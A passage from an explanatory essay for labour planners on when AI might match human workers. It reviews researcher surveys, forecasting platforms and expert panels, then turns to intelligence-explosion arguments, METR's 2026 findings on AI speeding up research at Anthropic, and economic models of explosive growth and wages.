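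The unevenness also makes it unlikely that any machine will ever be just as good as a person and no better. By the time machines can do the last few tasks, they will have had years to improve at the ones where they are already ahead. Human parity will therefore probably never take the form a planner might picture, an office full of artificial colleagues of average ability. Until machines can do those last tasks, which may take a long time, the same machine will do some of an employee's tasks better than she does and others too badly to be useful.

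## When do forecasters expect machines to match people?

Forecasts of when machines will match people range from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters define matching differently. Many predict only when machines will match people at cognitive work, which leaves out the manual work where machines are furthest behind. Forecasters also use different methods, each with its own sources of error.

### Surveys of AI researchers

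*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 researchers estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

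These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because researchers were asked in both questions to consider only what would be feasible.

The most likely reason for the different answers is that other questions came before the one about all occupations. Researchers first estimated when machines could do four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. Researchers who read "every task" without this preparation may have pictured the sort of task that appears in AI papers. The wording and the preparation changed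 together, so the survey can't show how much each contributed.

The gap also appeared in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put machines that could do every task about 45 years away and full automation of labour 122 years away. Both dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116.

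A date as distant as 2116 depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose the latest point a researcher gives is a 30% chance within 50 years. That answer fits equally well with the same chance in every year, which puts her 50% date 97 years away, and with a yearly chance that climbs steadily from zero, which puts it 70 years away.

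Results also depend on who answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that those at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner than the others did. People who think human-level AI is close are presumably more likely to attend a conference about it. Across the three conferences, the median respondent gave even odds that machines could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50.

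The newest survey in Grace's series, from December 2024, included a forecast that has already proved decades too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent, out of more than 1,000, expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Claude helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

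### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record. By the second half of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would appear. Their median forecast was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

The system has to pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also needs high scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. None of these tests measures whether it can do a job, and the Longterm Wiki warns that a system could meet all the criteria without being able to act independently enough to replace workers. The criteria could also exclude a system that takes over most office work but has no robot that can build the car.

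The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved about three years later and then back. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and April 2033 in a copy that the Longterm Wiki archived in February 2026, but later that year it had returned to 2030. Metaculus relies on scoring to encourage accurate forecasts, but this question can stay open until 2199, so many of its forecasters may never receive a score.

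Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" system with no robotics. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for this question. That date has passed without the question being resolved, and the median is now September 2027.

### Panels of experts and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Its definition of AGI is more useful to a labour ministry than the one on Metaculus. The AI must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. An AI can meet this definition while costing up to five times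 as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so an employer might not save money by using it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

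Panellists estimated when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which might be years after such a system first worked. An earlier question had a worse fault, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025). The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that 23% would choose "rapid" would be predicting that most would choose something else. The AGI question avoids this problem because a majority either agrees or does not.

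A median forecast also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Extending trends and building models

Another approach is to extend a measured trend, most often METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The forecast depends on which stretch of the trend is extended. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest estimate is roughly 110 days.

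The forecast date depends even more on the target. Suppose the best models can now do a 40-hour task, and machines will match software engineers when they can do a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours. Task length would have to double 5.6 times, which would take until mid-2028 at the latest pace or early 2030 at the historical one. If the target is a 40-year career, the dates become early 2030 and early 2033.

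Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regard the uncertain target as a huge weakness and doubt that any finite time horizon would do. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They want to date the "automated coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

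*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

where *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's central guesses, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists, were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. But he considered a present uplift of 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible figure, and that would more than double the wait, to 44 months. The group's full model also allows for growth in computing power and for AI speeding up the research itself.

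The AI Futures Project's forecasts change quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's help with research accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

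They now think that AI will probably become so useful in 2027 that a company would give up all its human researchers rather than go without it. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Machines may need data from other fields before they can match experts there, and METR's report does not cover how quickly anyone can collect it. Tadepalli also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration. One way it could is if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, but then Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their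 colleagues to use the newest AI rather than GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The point about other fields matters more for labour planning, because a model built on coding and AI research includes no data on how fast machines are improving at nursing, or even accountancy. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report, but they were reacting to the same document, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

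| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, scores at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average, and solves 90% of interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that an AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
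| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

None of these events would mean that machines match people. Only the Metaculus question requires any physical skill, and building one model car takes much less skill than doing a plumber's job.

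### How earlier forecasts turned out

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made one of the earliest forecasts of human parity. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". They still can't, more than forty years after that deadline passed. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, which turned out to be far easier for machines than tidying a bedroom. Concluding from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that machines will soon do all work is a similar leap.

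Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. His 2029 forecast looks less eccentric now that it is close to the Metaculus median, though it could still be wrong.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates closely resembled those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. A forecaster who chooses a date about twenty years away gets attention and is unlikely to have to answer for a mistake soon. The 2023 survey's date for machines that could do every task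 and the expert panel's median in 2026 were both 24 years ahead. That doesn't show that either is wrong, but it is a reason not to give their agreement much weight.

Some bold recent predictions have failed as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five predictions it has graded. The failures include the prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample favours people who promised a great deal.

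Todd checked a wider range of forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found mostly the opposite mistake. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the best model had scored 53% a year earlier.

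The expert panel has a similar record. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

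Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%. In *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their single most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

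The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about benchmarks and AI companies' revenue. Todd notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The record is therefore a good reason to bring forward the forecast dates for work that a computer can check, such as programming, but a much weaker one for bedside care, because hardly any of the scored questions involved physical work.

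### From a spread of dates to a planning horizon

A planner usually needs to know how likely machines are to match people within the life of a particular commitment, such as a degree course or a pension scheme. Planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, but a rough figure helps them judge whether a commitment could be affected.

The expert panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The planner therefore multiplies each probability by 0.8 to get a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. To estimate the chance by 2045, she can draw a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures, which gives 20% + (6/11 × 20%), or about 31%.

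The panel's earliest date is after 2035, so she has to assume a shape for the curve to estimate the chance of AGI by 2030 and by 2035. A straight line from zero in 2026 gives 6% by 2030 and 14% by 2035. A log-normal curve, which starts slowly and has a long tail, gives 2% and 11% if it passes through the panel's 25% and 50% dates. Because the panel has underestimated recent progress, she might also work out the chances if AGI took half as long as the panel expects.

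| AGI by the panel's definition, by | Straight line | Log-normal curve | Straight line, in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| 2035 | 14% | 11% | 29% |
| 2045 | 31% | 32% | 59% |

The probability depends on the forecaster at every date, although the choice of curve makes little difference by 2045. Metaculus puts the chance that machines will match people by the end of 2030 at about 50%, using a looser definition than the panel's, while the panel's dates imply 6% or less.

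On the panel's figures, a one-year bookkeeping course that pays for itself by 2030 is a fairly safe investment. A student who starts an accountancy degree at 19 will be 38 in 2045, with more than half of her working life ahead. The panel's figures imply nearly a one-in-three chance that by then machines will outperform most accountants at nearly all of their work, although the machines might still cost more than she does. For nurses, the figures are closer to an upper limit, because the panel's definition leaves out the bedside work that a machine would also have to do.

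## Would human-level machines set off runaway progress and growth?

Most forecasts stop at the date when machines match people, but the word "singularity" implies runaway progress or growth afterwards. This could happen through two feedback loops, in which AI designs better AI and machines produce the income that pays for more machines. Neither loop will necessarily run away, because each gain may be harder to achieve than the last. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, but nobody has shown that the speed-up will keep compounding.

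### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good expected a machine cleverer than people to design a better machine, and its successor to do the same. The weak point in his argument is that he didn't say how much better. If every machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, ability rises 117-fold in 50 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves each time, every machine still improves on its designer, but none is ever 22% more able than the first.

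The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

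Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument allows for a much slower course than the word "explosion" suggests. He also assumed in each premise that no obstacle, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop, gets in the way.

The case for human-level AI rests on the brain being a physical object. Chalmers thought that going beyond that level requires a method engineers can extend. Having children produces human intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a cleverer child each time. Copying a brain might have the same drawback, since engineers could make the copy without understanding it. Developers can extend machine learning by adding data and computing power or improving the algorithm.

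The step to superintelligence relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defended it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important, to show that a fairly small difference in ability had an enormous effect. But Turing worked when the field was new, so his example doesn't show whether someone as far above him as he was above the average would have achieved as much again.

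### Does each step get harder?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One of his main reasons is that researchers use up the easy ideas first, and he gives Moore's law as an example. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

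The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Research effort doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of the product. If chips had been doing the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. The yield is much lower in other fields. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

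Thorstad can reply that transistors aren't intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance. This is a good objection to the idea that twice the hardware makes a machine twice as clever. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, which could come from having more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. If engineers halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, they can run two on the same chips. Two researchers may still achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment.

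Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, collected several other objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). One is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster still wouldn't play chess. But machines that match human capabilities could already do a researcher's job, and a competent researcher who works ten times as fast is very useful.

Walsh also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it. Someone can become an excellent translator without learning how to train translators. AI research is unusual, however, because writing code and designing experiments are skills developers use to improve AI.

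Walsh's argument from computational complexity is harder to assess. For some problems, the work grows exponentially with the problem's size, so even a vastly faster computer can handle only slightly larger cases. But AI designers rarely need the best possible answer, and approximate answers have been enough so far. Walsh may be right that intelligence has a ceiling, but there is no particular reason for it to be just above the human level, and chess programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion.

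### The feedback in numbers

These objections leave open the quantitative question of what happens after AI takes over software research while the number of chips stays the same. Let *r* be the number of times software ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done on the software so far.

Each doubling of ability then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is twice as able, so it works twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives

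time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 40 months | The infinite series ends after about 41 months |
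| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 75 months | The series ends after about 110 months |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years | Growth slows |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 1,000 years | Growth almost stops |

No real process could complete an infinite number of doublings. At *r* = 2 the tenth doubling would take about 16 days, much less time than developers now need to train a leading model. Developers would also eventually run out of possible improvements, and *r* would fall as they approached that limit. The formula is still useful for showing how much a modest difference in *r* matters. Software improves a thousandfold in about six years at *r* = 1.2, but the same improvement takes 25 years at 0.8.

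Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined several kinds of software in 2024 and estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. After allowing for limits and training time, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress occurring in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

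Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some algorithms help only when developers train very large models. In the past, companies discovered such an algorithm and then used it with far more computing power, which made the discovery look better than it would have with a fixed number of chips.

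Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company's new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it compares them at this year's training scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. He expects the real correction to be small and unlikely to prevent an explosion, but the correction in his example would lower *r* by about 24%. That would take the 2025 median from 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion.

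Limited computing power could also slow the research directly, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If the amount of experimenting stays the same, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%, and *r* has to exceed 2 for the loop to run away. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, which brings the threshold back towards 1. But that doesn't help if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as big as the largest training runs.

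In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending and staff at four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all computing power alike, meaning researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips, but about zero when they counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models, meaning they couldn't make up for it at all. Four companies are too few to show which estimate is right.

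### What AI companies reported in 2026

The best direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities. METR's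 staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and disclosed that the redactions mattered, which is a reason to trust its staff, but readers still have to rely on their judgement. The index is also limited to well-specified tasks, the kind on which machines do best.

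Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

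*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two parts to that threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

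If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Suppose better software used to account for half of progress and extra computing power for the other half. For total progress to double without computing power growing any faster, software progress has to triple. If labour and experiments matter equally in producing software progress, tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's similar calculation, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, gives roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

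There are reasons to doubt the twelve. Experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since, though people may be no better at judging their own speed. OpenAI's survey of its researchers, which Tadepalli used to question METR's explanation, implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the new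 model's unusually high score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be important without speeding up progress overall, for instance if it only offsets the growing difficulty of the research. The situation may also have changed after the October finding. That finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about a run of product launches.

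In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This makes a self-improvement loop that runs on software alone more believable. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a bottleneck in it could stop such a loop.

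Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan has reservations about using loss to set these limits but wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. If companies did hold back, that would be the kind of deliberate decision that Chalmers's premises allow for.

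### Does a faster pace mean an explosion?

A doubled pace is compatible with either outcome. Suppose *r* is 0.5, and AI takes over a company's research so effectively that software ability doubles in 4 months instead of 12. The next three doublings take 8, 16 and 32 months. Anyone measuring progress in the first year would find two doublings instead of one, which looks like runaway progress, and the company stays ahead of its old pace for more than two years. But it takes 60 months to complete the fourth doubling, compared with 48 at the old pace.

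Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow. Runaway progress requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, that labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better models.

The findings changed his mind most about the supply of labour, which grew quickly with a moderate improvement in models. They also count against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, which implies that Anthropic's extra labour should have made little difference because its chip supply had not grown any faster. A bottleneck could still appear later. He considers an explosion "far from inevitable" but expects that full automation would make progress two or three times as fast even without one.

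*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this finding covers the next year. Pension schemes plan much further ahead than that. Anthropic also redacted the details about bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence for estimating what happens later.

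### From better software to a bigger economy

A thousandfold improvement in software would not produce a thousand times as many houses, so a growth explosion requires the gains to spread to everything else that people buy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones work out when this could happen and distinguish two kinds of explosion.

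In the milder kind of runaway growth, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. This can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is what each unit of machinery produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − *δ*. Today, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines don't need workers, that limit disappears, so steady improvement in *A* raises the growth rate year after year.

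In the more extreme kind, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This can happen if machines also produce the ideas that raise *A*. A simplified version of their equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 + *φ*)

where *φ* measures whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. If *φ* is above zero, *A* reaches infinity at the time 1/(*φA*₀^*φ*), where *A*₀ is its starting value. This is the same condition as *r* > 1, because *r* = 1/(1 − *φ*). Infinite output is impossible, so an economy on this path would run into some limit that the equation leaves out.

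Aghion and his co-authors also explain why neither explosion is inevitable. People use many goods and services together and can't easily replace one with another. A hospital with free, perfect diagnosis still needs operating theatres, for example. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains expensive, and the tasks that are hardest to improve determine how fast the economy grows.

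A simple formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose machines become *x* times as productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, and nothing else improves. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that the tasks are poor replacements for one another, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*)

If machines become ten times as productive at half of all work, output rises by 82%, and if they become infinitely productive at it, output only doubles. Even infinite productivity at 90% of the work raises output just tenfold, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

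Jones has since argued that these "weak links" will make the transformation slow. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, computers and the internet never moved growth far from that rate. He suggests that AI may be the latest big idea that keeps growth from slowing. A technology can also spread everywhere while its share of the economy shrinks. Computers fell from about 3% to 2% of American GDP in 25 years because their prices dropped so quickly.

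Jones doesn't regard this as the most likely outcome. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he concludes from simulations he made with Christopher Tonetti, another Stanford economist, that growth could "explode — but slowly". Their model, fitted to historical data, includes both the feedback from automation to new ideas and the weak links that restrain it. In the baseline, income per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. Growth accelerates much more later, as machines take over the remaining weak links.

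Erdil and Besiroglu argue for a faster explosion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as roughly a tenfold acceleration, to about 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years. They start from the premise that the supply of labour has always limited growth. A richer country can build twice as many factories, but it can't double its workforce in a year. If AI can replace workers, a company can spend its profits on more AI workers, and the larger workforce also produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once.

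How quickly this works depends on what the machines cost. Suppose people invest 30% of output and a tenth of the machines wears out each year. Growth of 30% a year then requires each dollar of machinery to produce about $1.33 of output a year. A dollar of capital now produces roughly 33 cents, with the help of workers. Machines that can do every job would therefore produce explosive growth if they paid for themselves in nine months, but not on their own if they took four years.

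Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones less about theory than about how the last jobs will be automated. Jones and Tonetti assume machines will take over tasks gradually, roughly as in the past, so the tasks still done by people limit growth for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens once machines can do nearly everything, and think this could come quickly. The 2% growth trend is weak evidence against them, since no earlier technology could replace nearly all workers. But robots are progressing slowly and models struggle to complete a whole office task to an employee's standard, which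 supports Jones for now. Even after robots catch up, power stations and mines will take years to build, and some customers will insist on being served by a person.

### What a planner has to decide separately

A labour ministry that writes "the singularity arrives in 2040" into a scenario assumes, at a minimum, that machines can do nearly all work and that growth takes off as a result. It may not notice the second assumption if it borrows its growth path from a chart like the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's, in which income per person rises almost vertically in a singularity.

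Suppose machines match human capabilities and the government pays everyone a fixed income equal to half of today's output per person. If output per person grows by 2% a year, it will be 22% higher after ten years, and the payments will take 41% of it. If it grows by 30% a year, it will be nearly 14 times as high, and the same payments will take less than 4%. Displaced workers are in the same position in both cases, but the scheme would be very hard to fund at 2% growth, while a small tax could cover it at 30%.

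AI could also improve itself rapidly without setting off runaway economic growth. If this happened before robots could do manual work, research would advance quickly and many office workers might lose their jobs, but the supply of builders, carers and electricians would still limit growth. A ministry would then need to train more of these workers.

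## What would happen to wages and jobs if machines could do all the work?

If machines could do every job, people might still work, but employers would have no reason to pay them more than a machine would cost for the same work. Economists who model this future mostly expect workers to receive a shrinking share of a growing total income. They disagree about whether wages would collapse as this happens. How well a family did would also depend on whether it owned some of the machines.

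### Why wages could rise and then fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and orders them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little, and walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Either machines or people can do the tasks up to a certain point on this list, called the frontier, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The frontier moves along the list as technology improves.

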